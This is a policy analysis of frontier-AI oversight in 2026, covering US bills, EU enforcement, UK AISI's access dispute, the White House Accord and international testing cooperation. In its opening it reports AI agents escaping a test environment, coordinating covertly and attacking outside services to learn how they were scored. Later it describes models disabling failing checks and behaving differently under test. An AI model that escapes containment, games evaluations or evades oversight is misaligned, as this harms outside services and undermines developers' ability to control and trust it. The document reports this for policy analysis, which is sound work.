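The break-in of July 2026 is a useful test of these laws because the models involved had not yet been released to the public. Several copies of these OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face (IFP). The evaluator METR later found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026), though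 some early accounts had described a single agent. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how their test was scored.

A rule requiring government tests before public release might have made no difference here, since OpenAI was still running the models internally. A duty to contain models during testing and a duty to report containment failures would have mattered more. Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add containment language to the FRONTIER Act because of the incident, according to *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026).

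IFP claims that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the break-in, which looks mostly right. California's SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, but only above thresholds as high as the FRONTIER Act's, which are far above any harm reported in July. New York's RAISE Act was not due to take effect until January 2027.

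One possible exception is that SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI was testing for hacking, not deception, so the agents' conduct counted. OpenAI could answer that escaping from a test environment isn't deception. Even if the duty applied, the report would have gone confidentially to California's emergency services office, not to the public.

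The FRONTIER Act copies much of SB 53's definition but drops the condition about death or injury, so a loss of control would be reportable even if it hurt no one. OpenAI would have had to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, but this report would also have been confidential. Representative Erin Houchin said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", but the bill provides only for anonymized, combined information about incidents in yearly reports to Congress and the President, starting in 2028. A verifier's published report might give more detail, if the company did not redact it. The power to stop a model would probably not have applied, since nothing reported about the break-in suggests damage near $1 billion.

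The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June, would have given OpenAI seven days instead. For the most serious threats, the Commerce Department would then have 48 hours to inform Congress (PYMNTS). IFP notes that the bill explicitly covers models a company uses only internally.

OpenAI's blueprint, published a month before the break-in, proposes incident reports for "deployed models". OpenAI had not released the models involved in the break-in, so a narrow reading of "deployed" would exclude it. But the blueprint also refers elsewhere to "internal deployments", and under that wider meaning OpenAI would have had to report the break-in. A statute that left "deployed" undefined could lead to disputes over whether companies must report incidents involving unreleased models, which are the hardest for outsiders to see.

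### Europe's first months with compulsory powers

The European Commission has had all four powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can restrict their access to the EU market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026). For a provider with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

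The Commission's first known targets are OpenAI and Anthropic, which both disclosed that agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October it had asked them how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open before the end of the month.

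The Commission may lack authority over this conduct. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers tests of models that are not yet on the market. If they are right, the Commission could punish a company for poor paperwork on a released product but could do nothing about agents that escaped during development. The FRONTIER Act avoids this problem by explicitly covering development and internal use.

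Staffing is the other limit. The 72 people in the EU AI Office's safety and compliance units would have to investigate two of the world's most advanced developers while supervising the rest of the industry. The posts planned for 2027 would increase their number by more than half. Four months is too short to judge the system, but the EU will need more experts to use its powers.

### Should UK AISI have similar powers?

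The Labour Party's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving UK AISI compulsory access would still require legislation. They mostly advise the institute to become less dependent on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted providers and to do more research on neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace what they do.

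Parliament could make a period of government testing a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. Such a law would have helped UK AISI in September, but it would not have removed the American objection. Companies would have had to choose between disregarding a White House request and launching later in Britain, and many would probably have accepted the delay. A legal duty could also worsen relations if companies that now share models voluntarily began to share only what the law required. The case for legislation will be stronger if the 17-day interruption is followed by others.

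### Would early rules fix the wrong standards?

A common objection to legislating now is that Congress would turn today's guesses into law. Khan notes that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Even familiar terms can take years to define. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later it was still not settled which incidents were serious enough to report.

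The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise the 10²⁶ threshold but not lower it. If better methods allowed companies to build equally dangerous models with less computing, those models would fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

Supporters can reply that a statute should grant the powers and leave the technical details to officials who can revise them. The FRONTIER Act mostly does this. The Under Secretary would review the rules for safety frameworks at least once a year and would have to revoke a verifier's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. Khan warns that a body which keeps revising its standards is always open to influence from the companies, because they know the most about the technology. Public consultation on each change gives some protection but slows revisions.

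The objection is much stronger against some powers than others. An overly broad definition of "incident" creates extra paperwork, but officials can narrow it later. Lawmakers can require companies to give testers access before anyone knows which tests will matter. Detailed orders about safeguards are riskier, because companies may keep a required safeguard after attackers have learned to get around it. Congress could therefore grant powers over information and testing now with little risk of locking in the wrong standards, and it could limit stop orders to short periods, as the FRONTIER Act does.

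OpenAI wants a federal framework to replace state rules on frontier safety. Khan's most practical warning is that if Congress cancelled those rules before the center had working tests and qualified assessors, companies would for some time face neither state nor federal oversight. The three bills under consideration in December avoid that risk by leaving stronger state laws in force.

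## The case against a larger government role

Much of the American writing against government oversight of AI dates from May 2026, after the New York Times reported that President Trump was considering a government veto over new models. The executive order he signed on 2 June set up a voluntary review instead, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). In July his outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, ruled out formal licensing, as PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) reported. Most of these writers were therefore arguing against compulsory approval, and some of their arguments apply much less to an office that only tests models and advises officials.

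### Can officials keep up with the companies?

Companies often develop a new model in months. The Center for Data Innovation's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) compares this with the five to nine years the Federal Aviation Administration takes to review the safety of a new aircraft.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that more speed would help. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't know what might go wrong. Developers have full access to their own models and still can't predict or eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. A government certificate would therefore give "at most a false sense of security".

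This is a good argument against certifying a model as safe in general. Testers usually ask a narrower question, such as whether a model can break into a particular kind of network. UK AISI didn't have to foresee every possible failure to find the vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic later listed. Government reviews of AI have also been much faster than aircraft reviews. In September, British testers had to wait 17 days for American agencies to finish theirs.

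Private auditors also have trouble keeping up. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. This objection to government testing therefore also applies to the outside audits that the White House now favours.

### From testing to licensing

The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, thinks a testing office could turn into a licensing office, and warns that Washington's good intentions "can mirror Beijing very quickly". Chinese regulators began with a registry of algorithms and safety reviews, a light requirement that companies met after releasing a product. Over time, the regulators began to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology.

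Critics of the Trump administration think this has already happened. Ten days after the June order, the government used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model. The Institute for Law & AI describes this as a de facto licensing regime. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says the same of the voluntary framework. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, by Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "a licensing system in disguise".

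Licensing could also protect the leading companies. AEI points out that complying with rules before release is expensive, and established companies can afford it more easily than new ones. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, adds that such rules tend to outlast their purpose unless they contain an expiry date.

Careful drafting can deal with much of this. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, for instance, Congress would have to vote again before the US center could license anything. The FRONTIER Act would not require audits of developers with less than $50 million in revenue.

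Drafting offers less protection against an administration that can use other powers. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president had no authority to make companies submit models for vetting, and proposed voluntary testing through the center and CISA, the cyber defence agency. The June order took a broadly similar approach, but the government then imposed the export controls anyway. The center had no power to impose them and, as far as anyone has reported, no power to prevent them. Keeping the center weak therefore did not stop the government from acting as a licensing authority.

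### Controlling and punishing companies

Londoño mainly objects that the White House has great power over AI companies and almost no rules for using it. The public doesn't know what made Fable too dangerous to sell or what made it safe enough to bring back. Officials relied on verbal evidence, published no expert assessment and negotiated with Anthropic in private. He dislikes how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and would not want its process copied for AI, but he considers it better than the White House's approach because the FDA must at least follow an established process and justify its decisions on technical grounds.

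The James Madison Institute worries that if a company can't earn money from a model until officials approve it, those officials can quietly demand unrelated concessions in return. The Competitive Enterprise Institute goes further in *Trump's AI plan clears the field — then occupies it*, saying that the real AI problem "is government itself".

Opponents also raise a First Amendment objection. The amendment generally forbids "prior restraint", or requiring government permission before someone expresses something. If courts treated a model as partly a form of speech, requiring approval before its release might be unlawful, according to an article carried by Encode, an AI policy group. The Center for Data Innovation notes that even the government's review of books by former national security officials has led to years of disputes.

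Londoño himself offers the best reply, which is that Congress should write a regime into law, with clear criteria that cover only significant risks and with limits on what regulators may do. This puts one of the administration's harshest libertarian critics fairly close to the FRONTIER Act's supporters, at least on procedure. Expert testers would also help, because an official who has to cite a test result can't as easily invent a danger to punish a company.

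That protection depends on testers being free to report what they find. Republicans and Democrats each have reason to doubt that they are when the other party is in power. Commerce Secretary Lutnick alleged that the Biden-era institute's standards served censorship, and many people on the left now distrust the Trump administration's reviews.

### Delay, cures and China

The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that the FDA's approval process has held back promising medicines and that a similar process would do the same to promising uses of AI. Lawfare's essay adds that if new companies can't work at the frontier, the public misses "new tools, cures, and fixes", and later inventors have less to build on.

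David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science and technology council, argues that overregulation could cause the United States to lose its AI lead over China (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He put that lead at six to nine months.

A two-week test would use up 5% to 8% of the lead Sacks describes, while a six-month review could use up most or all of it. The delay wouldn't necessarily grow from one model to the next, because a company can train the next model while officials test the current one. A two-week delay would mostly affect sales and users, who would have to use the previous model for two more weeks, whereas patients waiting for a drug often have no substitute.

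Sacks's estimate may also be out of date. In UK AISI's cyberattack tests, open Chinese models are now only four to seven months behind. Anyone judging how much delay the United States can tolerate needs measurements like these, and government testers produce some of them.

Helen Toner, interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, objects to barriers to release because, she says in the article carried by Encode, many of the most worrying risks come from how companies use their models internally. Delaying release would not reduce those risks and would only keep the public and independent experts without access for longer. Her objection is convincing against rules that apply only at release, but not against giving testers earlier access, as the draft SAFE AI Act would.

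Winter and Bullock reply that building government capacity would place only "negligible burdens on AI companies" and that taxpayers would bear the cost. This is plausible for hiring experts but less plausible for their list as a whole, which includes mandatory testing.

### Spending on defence instead

Some people would rather protect society from dangerous AI than have officials inspect it. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposes "defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technologies that favour defenders, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Winter and Bullock describe this as an attempt to avoid a "closed, centralized future".

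On this view, a government with money for a hundred good security engineers should have them repair hospital and power-grid software. Repairing a flaw stops every attacker who would exploit it, including one using an open-weight model that no American official can withdraw. Better ventilation and faster vaccines would also help against a pathogen, whether or not AI helped make it.

The United States can probably afford both. IFP's larger version of the US center would cost $84 million a year, about a fifth of what senators have proposed for the bureau that enforces export controls. Trump's June order also combined the two approaches, pairing the voluntary reviews with a cybersecurity clearinghouse and new defences for federal agencies.

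Testing also makes defence more efficient, because defenders can learn from it which flaws to fix before open models can exploit them. The competition for staff is harder to resolve, because someone who can judge a model's hacking skills could usually find and fix flaws as well. Governments should count the loss of that defensive work as a drawback of a large testing body, even though it doesn't appear in the budget.

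### Is political will the real shortage?

Some people who want much stricter regulation also doubt that hiring experts is the priority. They think governments already know enough to act but don't want to. They also suspect that technical people tend to favour faster AI development, so hiring more of them could make strict rules less likely.

There is good evidence for the first claim. Britain has a large testing staff but has not passed the binding rules that Labour promised. In the United States, the AI bills that cleared House committees over the summer were still waiting for a floor vote in mid-September. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wrote in *AI doesn't need a regulator. It needs a referee* (2026) that a well-functioning legislature, "if we had one", would bring order to the administration's changes of course.

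The European Union had the political will to pass a law with strong powers, but it has only a small staff to apply it. More political enthusiasm would not by itself give that staff the skills to investigate OpenAI or Anthropic. Neither a shortage of experts, as in the EU, nor a shortage of legal powers, as in Britain, explains every case.

New information can also change what politicians want. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which had placed requirements on developers. About 17 months later he set up a voluntary review, which the Center for American Progress says was triggered by Anthropic's Mythos model. Evidence of a dangerous skill seems to have led an administration that disliked regulation to act. But this only partly supports hiring more experts, because the administration was reacting to a model that Anthropic itself had announced.

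Evidence that technical hires favour speed is much weaker. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) accuses Sacks of steering policy to the industry's benefit while holding extensive AI investments. But Sacks is a venture capitalist who held a political post, so his case is little evidence about engineers in a testing office. The frontier company employees who signed the request for government help with pacing AI don't represent the whole workforce either, because they chose to sign. But they do show that a government could recruit technical people who worry about speed.

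An office's instructions probably matter more than its employees' opinions. If FAS and AFPI hired the same engineer, FAS would have that person study models that escape control, while AFPI might have them help American companies resist foreign rules.

### Leaving safety to courts and companies

Opponents of a larger government role still need a way to make companies careful. Sacks relies on product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. He considers safety the developers' job and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI "is becoming a panic".

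In September Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic that they could slow down whenever they liked. He objected to their request for an antitrust exemption "so you can form a cartel", and to an approval process that would replace liability. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, points out that the EU is also extending liability. From 9 December 2026 its strict product liability rules cover standalone software, so an injured person does not have to prove that the maker was careless. The EU has added this liability to regulation, whereas Sacks wants liability as an alternative to regulation.

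Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents without waiting for regulation. It works badly for the disasters that worry safety advocates most, because a court can act only after the harm and a company can't pay more than it owns. Winter and Bullock argue that markets handle such risks poorly because most of the damage would fall on people outside the company. Claimants would also need to show how a model failed, often with evidence that only the developer has.

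### The White House Accord

The administration's alternative is company-led oversight. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Elon Musk signed for xAI, which appears in later White House lists as SpaceX, his rocket company. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, are not among the six.

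The text is only a page long, with a second page for signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also keep models from hacking other systems.
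- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone else and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal duties. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed but called the accord only "a start". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

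The first version had no dates. On 3 December the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies and agreed some, as Reuters reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out the full list:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
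| --- | --- |
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum company standards for those controls into effect, and try to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance |

These dates make the promises easier to check, because by early January anyone can ask OpenAI or Meta for the name of its auditor. But companies only have to hire the auditors by then, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The auditors will also start up to a month before the minimum standards are due. Each company will write its own standards, and Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

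The board committee could still be useful. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A committee that hears directly from the safety team and the auditor might have taken those warnings more seriously. But its members would have a duty to a company that earns money by releasing models.

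### Who would check the auditors?

The accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One company might hire a firm to audit controls that the firm helped design, or exclude the most serious risks from the audit. Readers could then mistake a favourable report on a few controls for approval of the whole system.

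Desai's firm sells AI audits, so stricter qualifications could bring it business. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that careful firms need rules to protect them from cheaper, careless competitors, and it was written by an auditor who could benefit in the same way. Desai and the auditor could still be right, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor has a reason to prefer a lenient one.

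American accountants had the same problem. They mostly policed themselves until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor had also earned large consulting fees from the company. Congress then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms.

Professional bodies could do part of this work for AI without many government experts. They can require auditors to disclose their business ties, explain their methods and have other firms review their work, as Desai recommends. An American accountants' body has already partnered with an AI standards company to offer a review that combines an ordinary security audit with technical tests of AI agents, repeated every quarter.

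It is hard to judge whether an auditor tested a frontier model well. A reviewer would need to understand the model, repeat some of the tests and notice when the auditor had used a set-up too weak to show what the model could do. Some tests for biological and chemical weapons risks also depend on secret information that the government controls, so a purely private system would probably miss things in those areas that government testers could find.

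The government would need far fewer people to check a sample of audits than to test every model itself, but they would have to be at least as skilled as the auditors. They could also help settle disputes about whether auditors are independent. Sacks, who opposes government approval, has questioned the independence of METR, one of the best-known private evaluators, and a company's critics are unlikely to be satisfied with an auditor the company chose.

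Khan writes in a commentary on OpenAI's blueprint that most of what such a system needs does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it. The US center is the obvious place to start, but the officials Stan names as attending the December meeting came from the task force and the White House science office instead. In November, an Associated Press story published by ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies' progress.

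## The case for cooperation among national institutes

Most governments will never have a frontier developer in their country, but their citizens use the same few companies' models. Supporters of cooperation among national institutes think shared measurement is the most likely form of international oversight, because it doesn't require governments to ratify a treaty or give up any power. The institutes agree on how to run tests and report the results, and each government then decides how to respond.

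Cooperation also benefits each participant. Scores depend so much on the test set-up that two institutes can report quite different results for the same model, and a minister can't easily tell whether they disagree about the model or only about the method. If institutes share a method, a small one can rely on a larger one's results. Developers get fewer incompatible requests, and countries whose methods others adopt gain some influence over how the world judges AI.

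### How the Network works

The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024. DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They meet alongside large AI conferences, where government testers can also talk to academics and company researchers. Britain became coordinator in December 2025 and has since led the drafting of common guidance, though it can't give the other members orders.

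Until that month, the group was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British government said the change reflected long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, but did not explain why the network dropped "safety". Britain and the United States had removed the word from their own institutes' names earlier that year, though Canada and Singapore still call theirs safety institutes. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the US center takes part to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". The new name probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the network.

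### A joint test in ten languages

Members also run joint tests, mostly to find out whether their methods work. In 2025 Singapore's institute led one on whether models' safeguards work in languages other than English. The participants tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including French, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (prompts designed to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards). Both an AI model and people graded the answers.

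The safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. The AI grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. The participants concluded that translators need to adapt prompts to the local culture and that human graders need clearer instructions.

No member could easily have done this work alone, because few institutes employ people who can judge answers in both Telugu and Kiswahili. The work is less useful as evidence about today's frontier models, since the two models were well behind the best ones even then. The published list of participants includes every member of the Network except the United States.

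### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight points of agreement that the members published in February 2026. Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it, and describe it well enough for others to repeat. They should match the set-up to the question, since measuring the most a model can do takes a different test from measuring how it performs in ordinary use. The other points cover checking the quality of results, describing each evaluation separately, stating uncertainty, writing findings that non-specialists can follow, and testing across languages and cultures.

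In July, members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed their first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It is more detailed than earlier guidance and is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that a computer can grade. It builds on a draft standard from NIST.

Evaluators can easily inflate a score by trying several prompts and choosing the one that does best on the same questions they later report results on, because part of that score comes from luck. The guidance's most useful advice is to avoid this by splitting the questions into three groups. Evaluators use two to five questions to explore, 70–80% to tune the set-up, and the remaining 20–30% only once, for the final score.

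Dividing the questions this way makes the final score less precise. With a test of 200 questions, an evaluator might explore with five, tune on 150 and keep 45 for the final score. If the model got half of those 45 right, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, too wide to separate two models of similar ability. The document calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and an evaluator with thousands of questions could keep many more for the final score.

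The guidance also covers ways models can mislead testers. A model may find the answers online or switch off a check that it is failing, so evaluators should read its transcripts and cut off internet access unless the task needs it. A model may also behave differently when it detects signs of a test. Evaluators should report any case where a model mentions such signs, but it may detect them without mentioning them.

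The document leaves out many of the tests that matter most for frontier AI:

- tests of agents on long tasks
- attempts to break a model's safeguards
- measurements of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do
- studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous

OpenAI could not have learned from the guidance how to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The members covered automated tests first because new evaluators will probably start with them, and they plan to cover agents next. By the time they write that guidance, companies will have been selling agents for some time.

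UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how individual members of the Network have begun to address three of the five questions left open in February. Their answers are not yet the Network's common position.

| Question left open in February 2026 | Progress by July 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| How should evaluators test a whole AI system and not only the model inside it? | Singapore recommends realistic test environments and a mix of human and automated grading |
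| What should evaluators share? | Canada favours openness about aims and methods, but would withhold dangerous data and details of jailbreaks |
| What should come first when money and staff are short? | France would start from the decision that the result will inform, and run quick tests before thorough ones |
| Should every test start from a theory of how the model could cause harm? | No member's answer reported |
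| How flexible should report templates be? | No member's answer reported |

The fourth question shows that the members are far from sharing a view of danger. They broadly agree on how to measure a model's capabilities, but not on whether every measurement must concern a risk.

### Two-country agreements and shared software

Pairs of countries can cooperate more closely than the whole Network because they have fewer secrets to protect from each other. The United States and Britain signed an agreement in April 2024 to align their testing methods, run at least one joint test and look into exchanging staff. Their institutes then tested OpenAI's o1 model together before its full release that December. In the American part of the cyber testing, o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best earlier model in the comparison solved 14.

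The two institutes have kept working together since the US center's mission changed. They wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test logs, which the Network's July guidance recommends. Britain also agreed with Canada in 2024 to share expertise and make it easier for staff to move between their institutes.

Testing software has spread more widely than access to models. UK AISI's Inspect sends test questions to a model, handles errors and records everything the model does, so another institute can rerun the test without rebuilding it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use it, including some in the United States. The Network's guidance recommends both Inspect and Moonshot, a similar tool from Singapore.

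Free testing software lets a new institute start testing without first hiring a team of software engineers. But if every institute uses the same tool, a bug in it can affect all their results. Free software is also harder for a government to take back than access to models.

### How Britain lost access for 17 days

On 1 September 2026, before anyone outside government knew of a White House request, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic had not given the model to UK AISI first, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). It was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of pre-release testing. UK AISI was testing OpenAI's Astra that same week, according to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*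 (Jones, 2026).

On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day.

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure US systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Securing American systems first is reasonable if a model is good at finding security flaws. The claim of a standing policy is harder to believe, because UK AISI had tested Astra only three weeks earlier. American agencies may have finished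 with Astra by then, but nobody has said so publicly.

On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the Straits Times, described the reversal as a softer stance on international safety work. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reported that access returned after Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes. The restored access covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and London-based Google DeepMind.

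The 17 days run from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. Nobody has published the date of the request, so the real interruption may have been longer. For Mythos 5.1, at least 40 days passed between launch and the news that access had returned. The interruption also mattered more for Mythos 5.1 because it had no public version. British testers could presumably use the public version of Opus 5.5 like any other customer, though too late to report problems before release.

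In September, the White House seems to have been the obstacle to UK AISI's access. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to give international partners access "as quickly as possible", and an American company has strong reasons to follow a request from an administration that in June had barred foreigners from using its models. UK AISI therefore needs goodwill from the US government as well as from the companies, though people usually describe it as dependent on the companies. A friendly relationship with Anthropic or OpenAI does not secure access on its own.

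Close relations between the two testing bodies were not enough either. The US center belongs to the Network and had worked with UK AISI for more than two years, but the request came from a different part of the American government. Engineers can agree on how to test a model and still have little influence over an official who thinks allies should wait.

Still, informal cooperation was quick to repair. A minister's lobbying restored access faster than any legislature could have debated a bill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's conclusion that UK AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted seems right.

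The American explanation also suggests a possible compromise, in which the two governments agree that US agencies test each new model first and British testers get it after a fixed period, such as two weeks. The United States would keep its head start, and UK AISI would know when to expect the model. A written agreement would not bind a determined president, but officials would have to break it openly, whereas in September they only had to make a quiet request.

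### The Paris declaration

A month later, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted talks that produced a wider political agreement, the Paris declaration, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next day, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies that signed include Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

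The first of the declaration's three main commitments is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, including cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The signatories agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public collection of testing material. They see a role for the Network in making results easier to compare. But in February the Network's members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be, so the format is still unsettled.

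Under the second commitment, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose what their models can do and the risks they know of. They also promise to have ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, which would cover unreleased models like those in the July break-in. The promise to support independent evaluators is weaker, because it applies only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

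The third commitment, on incident warnings, is the least definite. The signatories call rapid alerts essential and see value in classifying incidents the same way and sharing news of serious ones promptly. They do not set a deadline for a warning or name anyone to receive it, so OpenAI and Hugging Face, which both signed, could not have learned from the text whom to call in July. On a new international arrangement, the signatories promise only to consider "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

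Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the declaration is too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign, and neither had China, Google or Meta. Only four of the Network's ten members were listed as signatories by 10 November, even though the declaration relies on the Network for some technical work.

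The published copies also differ slightly, in that the French and Dutch governments' versions include verification among the areas that need urgent results and the Canadian version does not. The word probably belongs in the list, because the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is the host's own text. Either way, the declaration does not explain how anyone would check whether a signatory had kept its promises.

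### No authority, no China and few poorer countries

Critics say that institutes without authority can only produce advice. The Network can't force a company to open its laboratory, and it couldn't restore Britain's access. Supporters can reply that individual members have such authority and can build shared methods into their own rules. The EU shows this most clearly. The code of practice that accompanies its AI Act calls for developers to show that their evaluations are sound and reproducible by others, which is close to what the Network recommends. A method that members agreed on voluntarily could then become part of a binding requirement in a market that few developers want to leave.

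Cooperation among national institutes works well for testing methods, but it doesn't help with decisions on which governments disagree, such as how much risk to accept. Two countries could run the same tests on a model, get the same scores and still make opposite decisions about its release.

China's absence is a more serious gap, because Chinese companies make the best open-weight models. Members can test those models without China's permission, as the US center did with GLM-5.2. But they can't see the models Chinese developers use internally, and Chinese testers have no part in writing the testing methods. Inviting China would be difficult while the United States describes the Network partly as a way to counter authoritarian governments. Leaving China out may also be one reason the members can share as much as they do.

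Cooperation brings small benefits to countries without an institute. Kenya is the Network's only African member, and the Network has no Latin American members. Anyone can read its guidance and download Inspect, and the ten-language test addressed a problem that American developers might otherwise neglect. But running the tests takes computing power and trained staff. Sierra Leone, for example, has signed the Paris declaration and can read any findings the other signatories publish. To find out whether a new model was safe in Krio, its most widely spoken language, it would need to train its own testers or persuade another country's institute to add the language.

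## The case for an international oversight body or treaty

National institutes can agree on how to test a model, but nothing obliges their governments to act on the results. Advocates of an international oversight body or treaty want governments to take on obligations to each other, such as following common rules, admitting inspectors, or pausing development when a model looks too dangerous. No body with such powers exists for frontier AI. Researchers have published designs for one since 2023, and in 2026 heads of government began asking for something similar.

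### Why countries might not act alone

A company can train a model in California and sell it in Kenya, and a criminal in either place can use it to attack a hospital in Norway. National rules may therefore fail to protect even the country that adopts them, as Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (July 2023). The paper's eleven authors include Robert Trager of Oxford University and researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

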